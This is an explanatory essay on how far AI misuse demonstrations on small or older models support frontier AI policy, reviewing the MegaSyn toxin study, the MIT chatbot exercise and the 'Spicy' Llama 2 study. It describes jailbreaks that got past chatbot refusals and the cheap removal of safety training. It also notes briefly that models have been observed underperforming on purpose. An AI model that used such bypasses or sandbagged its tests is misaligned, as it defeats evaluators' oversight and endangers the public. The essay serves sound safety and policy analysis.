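# Do AI misuse demonstrations on small or outdated models apply to frontier AI policy?

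## What has to hold for a demonstration to apply to current AI systems

In a misuse demonstration, researchers either get an AI system to help with a harmful act or defeat the protections that should stop it from helping. The act might be a scam, an intrusion into a computer network or a step towards a weapon. Lawmakers cite such studies as evidence of what AI makes possible, although the model was often small, lightly protected or already out of date when the study appeared. How much a result shows about current systems depends on its external validity, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as whether an effect survives changes in the people, settings, treatments and outcomes. The paper calls this question especially pressing for AI because the systems change so fast.

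Policy debates about misuse mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies protect these models from misuse with safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring user accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. A demonstration can therefore reveal an ability in the model or a weakness in its safeguards, and many studies reveal only one.

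### Why researchers test small and older models

Much academic work uses open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. The smaller ones, with a few billion parameters, run on equipment that a university department can afford. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which independent groups cannot afford. Paying to use a finished model is far cheaper, but a serious test also needs elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, reasoning time or further training. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists the expense of elicitation among the reasons standard tests can understate what frontier systems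 can do. The price of basic access may be falling, however. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would offer free access to its models, starting with 10,000 academics.

Some research requires access to a model's internals. *RACC* (2026), a paper on measuring how thoroughly a set of safety tests covers a model, relies on hidden states, the intermediate values a model computes on the way to an answer. Closed commercial services do not expose these values. The paper covers models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and leaves much larger frontier models as an open question, a caveat typical of the field. Even professional evaluators often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can query a model and read its answers but cannot look inside. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access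 To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

Researchers can also lose access to a frontier model that its developer hosts, which cannot happen with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, Anthropic cut off all customers from those two frontier models after a US export control directive. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Anthropic released the later Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, and according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the British government's AI Security Institute did not get to test it before release.

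Providers' terms of use can also restrict testing of current systems. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five large AI providers as of November 2025. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the terms would rule out independent red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and proposed a standard addendum to permit genuine research. Longpre, Yong and colleagues (2024) had earlier written in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that some researchers feared account suspensions or legal reprisal for testing in good faith. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, however, OpenAI had extended its legal protections to academic model safety research,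 and the AI company Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing.

Publication adds delay. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI and found that the newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review. The sample was hand-picked, so these figures describe only those studies. However, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026), a far larger audit, found that the typical paper tests models below the frontier of its day.

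Slow publication only partly explains why studies test old models. In medicine, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. The gap arose because 62% of the trials tested model families that their developers had discontinued. Among studies of families still under development, trials lagged no further than other designs. That comparison included only 22 trial records, and the study covered medicine rather than misuse, but it suggests that careful research doesn't have to rely on old models.

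An old model is sometimes a good choice. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) studied how different judges score the same answers, using two open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models' age matters little for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when a reader takes such a study as a measurement of what AI can do now.

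### From the test to the policy claim

Citing a misuse demonstration to support a rule for current AI usually relies on four inferences, and studies seldom state all of them. The inferences are from the tested model to current models, from the tested configuration to the deployed one with its safeguards, from the proxy task to the harmful act, and from the test date to the date when the rule applies.

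Either an ability or an attack can carry over from one model to another. Researchers call it transfer when an attack developed on one model also works on another. Bengio and colleagues warn that malicious actors may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones, where tighter control and monitoring make flaws harder to find directly. How far this warning applies depends on how similar the models are. It also matters which open model a study used. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so applying a result from a leading open model to the best closed models requires much less extrapolation than applying one from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023.

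The configuration matters because people use AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a chat interface, filters and tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that evaluation outcomes "may depend substantially on the system configuration and evaluation setup". The commentary *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, for example, describes Claude Fable 5 as a version of the Mythos model with additional guardrails, so the same underlying model is available in two configurations. Iacono notes that Anthropic could also route requests that triggered Fable 5's safeguards to a different model, Opus 4.8. A tester who sent Fable 5 harmful requests might therefore have been grading Opus 4.8's answers.

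Researchers who remove a model's safeguards learn what the model can do, but they may overstate what an ordinary user can get from it. Testing the public product instead may understate the model's ability because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the guardrails hide it and query limits can leave too little data for firm statistics. The difference between the two approaches matters much less for open-weight models, since whoever downloads the model also chooses its configuration, and the safeguards are much easier to remove.

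A proxy task is a safe task that researchers test in place of a harmful one, such as a written exam on laboratory procedure in place of work with a dangerous pathogen. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a model's failure at the proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the harmful task. If another route leads to the harm, a model could fail the exam and still be dangerous. For success at the proxy to count as a warning, it must be close to sufficient for success at the harmful task. An exam on laboratory procedure could meet the first condition and fall well short of the second, because a person with all the right answers may still lack the materials or the manual skill.

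Many demonstrations don't test whether anyone could use a model's harmful output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that red-teaming exercises end as soon as such output appears. Researchers can test this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people with a model perform than people without it. A related concept is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already allow. An uplift study may produce a null result, meaning no statistically significant effect, but this doesn't prove that there is no effect, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon and that linking test results to real-world harm remains difficult.

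The last gap is time. Bengio and colleagues write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. If a paper appears nine months after the release of the model it tested, and a law citing the paper takes effect two years later, the law will apply to models almost three years newer than the one tested. Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for how well a conclusion is still supported after such changes. The claim that "large language models score 68%" on a test can become false without anyone noticing as new models are released, even though it remains true that a particular model scored 68% in September 2024. Supporters of a rule that covers future models also need to forecast what those models will be able to do. Developers often look for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that should appear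 before the dangerous ones, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has good methods for establishing that one ability will arrive before another.

Some rules depend on fewer of these inferences. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies of it, so old open models remain in circulation. A rule aimed at their misuse does not require showing that demonstrations on them also apply to frontier models.

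### What success and failure establish

When a small model completes a harmful task, the result sets a minimum for that model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound and treat it as conclusive for the ability shown. If ability at the task does not fall with scale, then a stronger model can complete it too.

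The premise is usually reasonable but not guaranteed. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented models from learning about biological threats. A large new model trained on filtered data could do worse on the subject than a small old one. Abilities are also uneven, and leading systems still fail at some tasks that look simple.

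If the small model fails, then *w* < *T*. The premise establishes only that *s* ≥ *w*, so the strong model's ability may lie on either side of *T*, and the failure sets no upper limit on what stronger models can do.

A test may not even set an upper limit on what the weak model can do, because it measures only what the testers managed to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) also regards developers' own tests as lower bounds on capability. A model may even underperform on purpose, as researchers have observed in experiments.

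Failure to find a dangerous ability can still be useful evidence, but only if the evaluators are better than any likely attacker at drawing out the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess an existing model's misuse risk under this condition. Evaluators might, for instance, have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further. They lose this advantage once the weights are public, because attackers can then remove the safety training or train the model further themselves.

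The strength of a system's safeguards depends on what the developer has built and cannot be inferred from the model's size. An attack that defeats a small model protected only by refusal training has not been tested against input filters, output filters or a team that closes suspicious accounts, so its success is weak evidence of how it would fare against a system that has all of these. The exception is an attack that transfers because both systems share the same weakness. A failed attack also does not prove that strong safeguards will hold, because a more skilled or patient attacker may succeed later.

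### An invented example

The probability that a harmful request yields real help is the probability that it gets past the safeguards multiplied by the probability that the resulting answer is useful. All figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 90% of attempts to misuse an old model pass its safeguards and 10% of the resulting answers are useful, so 9% of attempts produce useful help (0.90 × 0.10). On a new model, only 5% of attempts pass but 80% of the answers are useful, so 4% of attempts produce useful help (0.05 × 0.80). The rate of useful help per attempt has dropped by a little more than half. Someone who tested only the safeguards would conclude that the new model is 18 times harder to misuse, and someone who tested only the answers would conclude that it is eight times more helpful to a criminal.

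Small changes in the assumptions can reverse that result.

| Invented case | Attempts that pass | Answers that are useful | Attempts that yield useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Old model, better elicitation | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| New model | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| New model, stronger filters | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| New model, effective new jailbreak | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| New model, jailbreak that garbles the answers | 20% | 30% | 6% |
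| New model, open weights with safeguards removed | 100% | 80% | 80% |

With 80% of its answers useful, the new model is the worse of the two if its safeguards let through more than 11.25% of attempts. As the garbled answers show, researchers should measure usefulness on the answers that got through. An input distorted enough to get past a filter may also confuse the model, and a score from a version without safeguards would not reflect this.

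Published figures often don't separate the two factors. Studies commonly report an "attack success rate", but in the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, success could mean anything from not refusing to giving an answer that could plausibly cause harm. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. One automated method counted an obviously joking news headline about a pizza-powered Tesla as a successful attack because the answer contained no refusal. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on identical answers from two models, the success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the judges ranked the models' vulnerability in opposite orders, although only one of those two differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

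A success rate per attempt also doesn't account for repeated attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker with the hypothetical 4% rate who tries 25 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one useful answer. If the company closes the account after five tries, the chance is about 18%.

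## The demonstrations lawmakers cite, and what each one tested

American lawmakers have cited three early misuse demonstrations in their own announcements or heard about them from expert witnesses. They are a 2022 chemistry experiment with a specialised drug-design program, a June 2023 classroom exercise with a mix of public chatbots, and an October 2023 test of an open-weight large language model with its safeguards removed. None of the studies compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so none measured uplift.

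### The drug-design program

Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published the chemistry experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses machine learning to look for medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to speak at a conference about how its technology could be misused. Ekins writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a slide presentation that reproduces part of the paper, that the team had never thought about this before.

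The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and ranks them using other models that predict what each molecule would do in the body. It normally avoids toxic candidates, but for the experiment the team had it look for them. In under six hours on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical warfare agents, and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

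The experiment had no comparison group or laboratory stage. The team made none of the molecules and did not assess whether anyone could make them. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the most alarming ones need particular caution because predictive models tend to be less reliable on inputs unlike their training data. Urbina and colleagues reported that the generated molecules were entirely separate, in their chemical properties, from the compounds used to train the toxicity model, which were mainly pesticides, environmental toxins and drugs. The program did find VX, which was not in its training data. This suggests that the search could identify highly toxic molecules, but the paper cannot show how many of the new ones would be as deadly as predicted.

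*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-discovery methods, draws a narrower conclusion from the experiment than most press coverage did. According to the review, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a therapeutic design tool and how many candidates the search then yields, but it did not establish that those candidates were toxic. Urbina and colleagues themselves noted that making a harmful substance still takes some expertise in chemistry or toxicology, although they thought machine learning dramatically lowered the technical threshold.

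Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues at Spiez, including Invernizzi, called the result a wake-up call in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), but pointed out that ways of making traditional chemical weapons are already known and partly published. An attacker would find those easier to use than a novel design, so the marginal risk could be small even if every prediction were right.

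The model's type matters more here than its size or age. MegaSyn is specialised design software, not an early chatbot, and it had no refusal training to defeat, so the experiment did not test the safeguards on frontier language models. It is evidence about specialised design software, which runs on modest equipment. Urbina and colleagues noted that similar open-source tools are readily available. Someone proposing a rule for general-purpose frontier models would need other evidence.

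Officials took an interest almost immediately. Ekins lists a meeting with White House science and security staff in March 2022, a talk in June to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons), and an invitation in August from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The FBI also called. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* also reported the White House briefing, and quoted Lentzos's hope that the research could be "a useful springboard for policy development". In a later slide, Ekins questioned whether the work should have been published at all, and whether people might use restrictions on AI as a broader attack on science.

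The first sign of the paper in a lawmaker's writing is a shared phrase. In October 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, urged the White House to address the risks that AI poses to biosecurity. She asked for the same vigilance that people apply to "physical resources such as molecules or biologics", according to the passage quoted in DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI*. Those words also appear in the last sentence of the chemistry paper. Whoever drafted Eshoo's text had probably read the paper, but a shared phrase doesn't establish how much the experiment influenced the request. The experiment also concerned chemicals, while Eshoo was writing about biology.

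A year later, the Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken, 2023) used the experiment in its introduction to illustrate concerns about misuse. That passage kept the qualifier that the new molecules "were predicted to have even higher toxicities", but did not mention that nobody had made them. The report's summary does say that oversight has to take into account the feasibility of producing AI-generated designs. It sets out options for Congress that range from relying on existing oversight to creating a new agency.

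### The classroom exercise

The second study came out of "Safeguarding the Future", a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four non-scientist students and instructors spent one hour testing whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. People with graduate-level scientific training did not take part. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and co-founder of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, conceived the study.

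Each group had one computer for the chatbots. They could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, with a limit of 25 questions, as well as the older GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and various others, some of them open-source. By the end of the hour, the chatbots had suggested four viruses and supplied information about acquiring them, including ways around some of the controls meant to prevent this. Two groups used known jailbreaks to overcome occasional refusals, and the remaining group met no refusals.

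The study had no control group, and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to separate what the chatbots contributed from what the same people would have found anyway. Soice and colleagues attribute most findings to "the chatbots" collectively, so readers can't tell which answers required GPT-4 and which a weaker model could have given. The written account relies on what each group reported at the end of the session. The participants had also already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they were not typical members of the public.

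Soice and colleagues acknowledged much of this. Their methods section describes the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They also wrote that chatbots could not yet walk non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this mostly to limited public knowledge of which viruses could cause one, and less to weaknesses in the models or their safeguards. Of the four suggested viruses, they thought only smallpox would be certain to cause a pandemic if released, and they judged it out of reach for non-scientists. The chatbots had overlooked one of the obstacles to obtaining it.

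The exercise was an adequate test of safeguards for its date. One group that gets harmful answers without a single refusal is enough to show that the safeguards of spring 2023 had gaps, even without a control group. The paper's larger claim is that language models will make pandemic viruses widely accessible to people with little or no laboratory training. Supporting that claim would require evidence of uplift and some evidence that the participants could have acted on what they learned, and an hour of questions provides neither.

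Even so, Soice and colleagues proposed that independent experts evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3 before its general release, that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and that suppliers screen all orders for synthetic DNA. They considered the findings worrying enough to publish without a more rigorous study.

MIT Media Lab's *A.I. bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, which carries a New York Times story from April 2026, reports that Esvelt also asked ChatGPT in 2023 for help assembling a deadly pathogen and received accurate instructions. Esvelt packed the unassembled biological components in a box, and a colleague took it to a White House meeting on biological risks. An expert had asked the questions and could recognise a correct answer, so the demonstration provided less evidence about what a novice could do than the classroom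 exercise had.

### The modified Llama 2

Four months after the classroom paper, a team that included some of the same researchers tested an open-weight model in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, who spent one to three hours investigating whether someone could obtain the 1918 influenza virus for use as a weapon. The researchers chose this virus partly because people today have considerable immunity to its descendants, so it would probably not spread if released.

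Participants sent their questions to two versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and could search the web for papers the models suggested. The "Base" version had Meta's safety training. Other developers had trained the "Spicy" version further so that it would no longer refuse requests. Gopal and colleagues then trained Spicy on virology papers, which did not appreciably change its ability.

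Gopal and colleagues tried to address external validity directly in their design. They wanted to learn about future open-weight models, which they assumed would be more capable and much better protected than Llama 2. Because no such model existed, they told participants to state their supposed intentions openly, so that even Llama 2's weak safeguards would respond as reliably as those of a well-protected future model. Comparing Base with Spicy would then show the effect of removing good safeguards. The researchers extrapolated from Llama 2's answers to account for the greater abilities of future models.

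Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction to make only overtly malicious requests. The Base model almost always refused these requests, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found Spicy much more helpful. No participant obtained enough information to acquire the virus by any route, although one came very close.

The researchers then looked for the missing pieces themselves. They found that Spicy could supply each one if asked the right question, and that they could complete an entire route in less than an hour. But they knew what to ask and which answers to ignore, whereas the participants lost considerable time to invented facts and citations. The researchers' run is best read as elicitation, since it showed what information the model could produce. The participants' results are a better guide to what it gave users without that knowledge.

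Both versions had essentially the same knowledge, and Gopal and colleagues confirmed that Base also provided the information after a laborious jailbreak. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the safeguards. It cannot show the model's marginal risk, because the study had no group with only the internet. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that people use language models because they make public information easier to find and understand, and that how easy a task seems affects whether people attempt it. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

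The study's most durable finding is that Llama 2's safeguards could be removed for about $200, compared with the $3 million to $6 million that Gopal and colleagues estimated for renting the computing power to train the model. The safeguards' weakness does not depend on Llama 2's modest ability, so refusal training alone would offer little protection for a stronger open-weight model either.

Gopal and colleagues, however, presented their claim about catastrophic misuse as a forecast. They wrote that unrestricted release of current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that unrestricted release of future models would. They therefore recommended holding developers liable for catastrophic damage caused by models whose weights they release or fail to secure, and requiring them to carry insurance. The proposal would have imposed a real burden on developers, although its cost was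 meant to vary with each model's biological capabilities.

### The Budd–Markey bills

Senators Edward Markey (D-Massachusetts) and Ted Budd (R-North Carolina) introduced two bills on AI and biological threats in July 2023, about a month after the classroom paper. The announcement (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023) referred to "increasing warnings" that AI might help develop weapons, but named no study.

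One of the bills, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, would have ordered a federal health official to assess whether AI, including open-source models and large language models, could be used to develop pathogens or chemical weapons. The text contained no findings about existing models and placed no restriction on developers. Eshoo, who introduced the House version with the Republican Dan Crenshaw, spoke with more certainty about much of what the bill would have assessed. In a statement on Vote Smart's *Reps Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*, Eshoo said that without safeguards AI "can be used to design new, lethal biological agents". AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*.

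Senators Budd and Markey reintroduced the other bill, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, in February 2025, and this time they cited evidence. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2025) refers to the chemistry experiment, the MIT exercise and a recent newspaper report.

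The senators dated the chemistry paper to 2019, but the team first presented the work at the Spiez conference in 2021 and published it in March 2022. The senators also wrote that AI could quickly design new compounds "that were highly toxic", without mentioning in their release that the paper's results were predictions and that nobody had made the compounds. Tampa Free Press' *North Carolina, Massachusetts Lawmakers Intro Bill To Address Biological, Chemical Weapons* repeated the wrong date and strengthened the claim to "alarming efficiency".

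The senators left out more about the MIT exercise, including the one-hour limit, the small groups, the lack of a control group and the statement that the work was not rigorous. They also omitted the acknowledgement that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They described the exercise as a study conducted by students, but the students were participants in an exercise that Esvelt conceived and two colleagues supervised.

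The paper is partly responsible. Its short summary states that AI "threatens to allow people without laboratory training to identify, acquire, and release viruses". The release uses much the same wording but changes "threatens to allow" to "can help". The paper's caveats come several pages after its abstract and summary, so a congressional aide who read only the opening would have missed them.

By February 2025, the classroom exercise was 20 months old and the chemistry experiment almost three years old, but the newspaper report was from that same month. The senators cited the Wall Street Journal's finding that the Chinese AI app DeepSeek could "provide instructions for a bioweapon attack". This was evidence about a system people were using at the time, but the release does not indicate whether the instructions would have worked or added anything to what was already available.

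These defects probably don't matter very much for this bill, which would only have required the Secretary of Health and Human Services to draw up a strategy for responding to AI misuse. The senators concluded only that the papers "suggest that there is a potential" for such misuse. Weak evidence can justify planning, because if the concern proves unfounded, the result is an unnecessary plan. The senators had also introduced a bill with the same title in 2023 without citing either paper, so there is no basis for saying the studies prompted the legislation. The same two sentences would be poor support for a ban on releasing model weights, and a reader who saw them only in the senators' release could not know that.

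### Demonstrations before California lawmakers

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of powerful models, and companies providing the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against critical harms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill would also have created a state body to oversee the development of such models.

In August 2024, the day before the bill faced a decisive committee hearing, Esvelt took part in a demonstration for state lawmakers and spoke in support of the bill at a press conference. Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing* reported that Esvelt thought existing models were not yet good enough to help someone cause a pandemic, because they still made errors that would mislead an attacker. Esvelt thought they might be good enough in two to five years.

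Here a researcher used a demonstration to argue for a restriction, with the main caveat stated openly. The argument relied on the forecast. Ari Kagan, an adviser to one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, went further and treated the uncertainty as a reason to pass the bill, since it would make companies test for the dangerous ability. This complicates the distinction between assessment and restriction, because a duty to test burdens developers but also produces the evidence that a demonstration on older models can't provide.

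Opponents of SB 1047 also cited evidence. A letter published by House Science Committee Democrats argued that testimony at an October 2023 hearing "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047" and warned that the bill would push developers away from open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Esvelt addressed lawmakers again in May 2025, in slides for the State Assembly's privacy committee. The slides, *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), describe the Llama 2 study and note that it had no internet-only control. They give the number of participants as 20 instead of 17, but are otherwise considerably more careful than the senators' release from three months earlier. They state that current models could give most malicious actors only limited aid, and they include two controlled studies from early 2024 that produced null results.

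Esvelt argued that those results no longer settled the matter because the models had improved. The slides cite newer evidence from a test of practical virology knowledge, on which frontier models outperformed experts in the experts' own specialities. Esvelt expected substantial uplift within one to three years, between 2026 and 2028, which largely agrees with the August 2024 estimate of roughly 2026 to 2029. The slides also report that companies had repeatedly patched their closed models to stop them disclosing material that red-teamers had found. Refusals in 2023 are therefore weaker evidence of how models would refuse in 2025, at least for closed models. Esvelt recommended mandatory safety testing with public reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and liability, and noted that such rules could apply only to large companies.

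That September the same committee considered SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) opens by referring to catastrophic harms "that many experts have warned of" and to a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. This emphasis on expert opinion and the state's own policy process makes it harder for a reader to trace the case for regulation to any particular test.

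### The executive order, hearings and official reports

The same difficulty arises at the federal level. A week after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, described its provisions to a Senate subcommittee. According to *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (Inglesby, 2023), the order identified a risk that AI could substantially lower the barriers to biological weapons. Most of its provisions concerned assessment. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on evaluating and red-teaming models, and it required companies developing the most powerful models to report their test results to the government. It also required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders.

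In support of the order, Inglesby referred to "early technical studies from nongovernmental research teams" and called them "quite worrying". Inglesby named no studies in this passage, so readers cannot check which models the teams tested or whether the studies had control groups. Inglesby acknowledged that the risks needed more evaluation, but also recommended action beyond assessment, asking Congress to require developers to test models with significant dual-use risks, and to let the health department require every buyer of synthetic DNA, whatever their funding, to use a supplier that screens.

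In a footnote to the testimony, Inglesby cited Eshoo's October 2022 letter to show that government officials had identified AI's biological risks as a priority. The citation is accurate, since the letter does express an official's concern. But a reader who looked it up would find only a congresswoman's warning. They would have to recognise the phrase it shares with the chemistry paper to suspect that the warning may have drawn on a computer experiment with untested molecules.

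Federal officials heard the researchers' arguments. Urbina's team briefed the White House in 2022, and Esvelt's box was taken there in 2023. SecureBio, which is affiliated with Esvelt's research group, later sent NIST four recommendations for carrying out the executive order, one of which was to discuss biosecurity in NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. These contacts don't show that the demonstrations determined what went into the order, which President Donald Trump has since rescinded.

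By the end of 2025, congressional witnesses could draw on better evidence. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a House subcommittee about several benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Some language models outperformed expert virologists on a test of virology knowledge. On another benchmark, the best models did better than most human experts at tasks such as designing DNA fragments and managing robotic laboratory equipment. Pannu also reported less impressive results, including a computational biology test in which AI agents were far from working autonomously. Unlike the 2023 exercises, these tests had fixed scoring. They also covered newer models, which narrows the gap between the tested models and current ones, but they are still proxy tasks.

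Pannu also distinguished between two risks that the Budd–Markey release had blurred together. General language models mainly increase the number of people capable of an attack, while specialised biological models could make the worst possible attack more severe, known in the field as "raising the ceiling of harm". The chemistry experiment used a specialised model and the MIT exercise used general ones, so the two studies support different concerns and possibly different rules. Pannu mostly asked Congress for assessment, including giving the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the authority to define which abilities of biological models are dangerous, with a review at least every six months. The clearest restriction Pannu proposed was a law on gene synthesis, which would apply to the trade in DNA.

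Newer demonstrations use current models but still lack a comparison group. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), another copy of the New York Times story, reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release. In the summer of 2025, the chatbot told Relman how to plan a massacre. But as with Esvelt's box, a specialist asked the questions and judged the answers, so the transcript doesn't show what a less knowledgeable person could have done with them.

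Lawmakers have also relied on the authority of people in the industry. In July 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, opened an inquiry into the government's biosecurity rules. *Sen. Ossoff Raising Concerns About Bioterrorism & Biosafety Associated with Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff, 2026) attributes the inquiry to an open letter in which researchers and the heads of several AI companies called for compulsory screening of DNA orders. The document cites no study. The signatories may well know more about current models than has been published, but outsiders have no method or result to examine.

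None of the three early demonstrations appears in the Congressional Research Service briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (updated November 2026). The briefing does include the caveat, missing from the senators' release, that AI-generated designs may not be viable and that someone would have to make and test one to learn whether it had any practical value. Its evidence of misuse comes from what people have done with released models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some users had circumvented its biosecurity safeguards, but it described them as working scientists and did not claim that they intended harm.

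The briefing also describes a White House policy of November 5, 2026, that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the equipment for making it, only from certified suppliers, which must verify both the customer and the sequence ordered. These duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Soice and colleagues had recommended DNA screening in 2023, as had many others. Of the proposals in their paper, screening depends least on how well their exercise represents later models, because a dangerous order is worth stopping whether the customer had help from GPT-4, a newer model or no AI at all.

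## The view that a weak model's success is reason enough to act

The two research teams that tested chatbots on pandemic viruses in 2023 both recommended new rules, although neither claimed that its models could already cause the harm it feared. People who favour early regulation see no contradiction in this, because they take a weak model's success as a warning about its successors. They argue that lawmakers who wait for the same result on a frontier model will act only after the harm has become possible.

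### The early-warning argument

The argument starts from the fact that legislatures act more slowly than AI developers. Transformer, an AI policy publication, warned during the debate over California's SB 1047 that if lawmakers wait until a model crosses a danger line and then need another 24 months to pass a law, they may be too late. Delay is riskier with open-weight models, which, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), come with "no undo button".

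The most conclusive proof of the worst harms would be a catastrophe. Even Governor Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 and wanted policy to rest on empirical evidence, said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The working group he convened after the veto similarly argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that evidence includes prediction as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. But physicists understand nuclear weapons far better than anyone understands how AI abilities will develop. Lawmakers can also get stronger evidence than a weak model's success without waiting for a catastrophe, for example from a controlled experiment on a frontier model.

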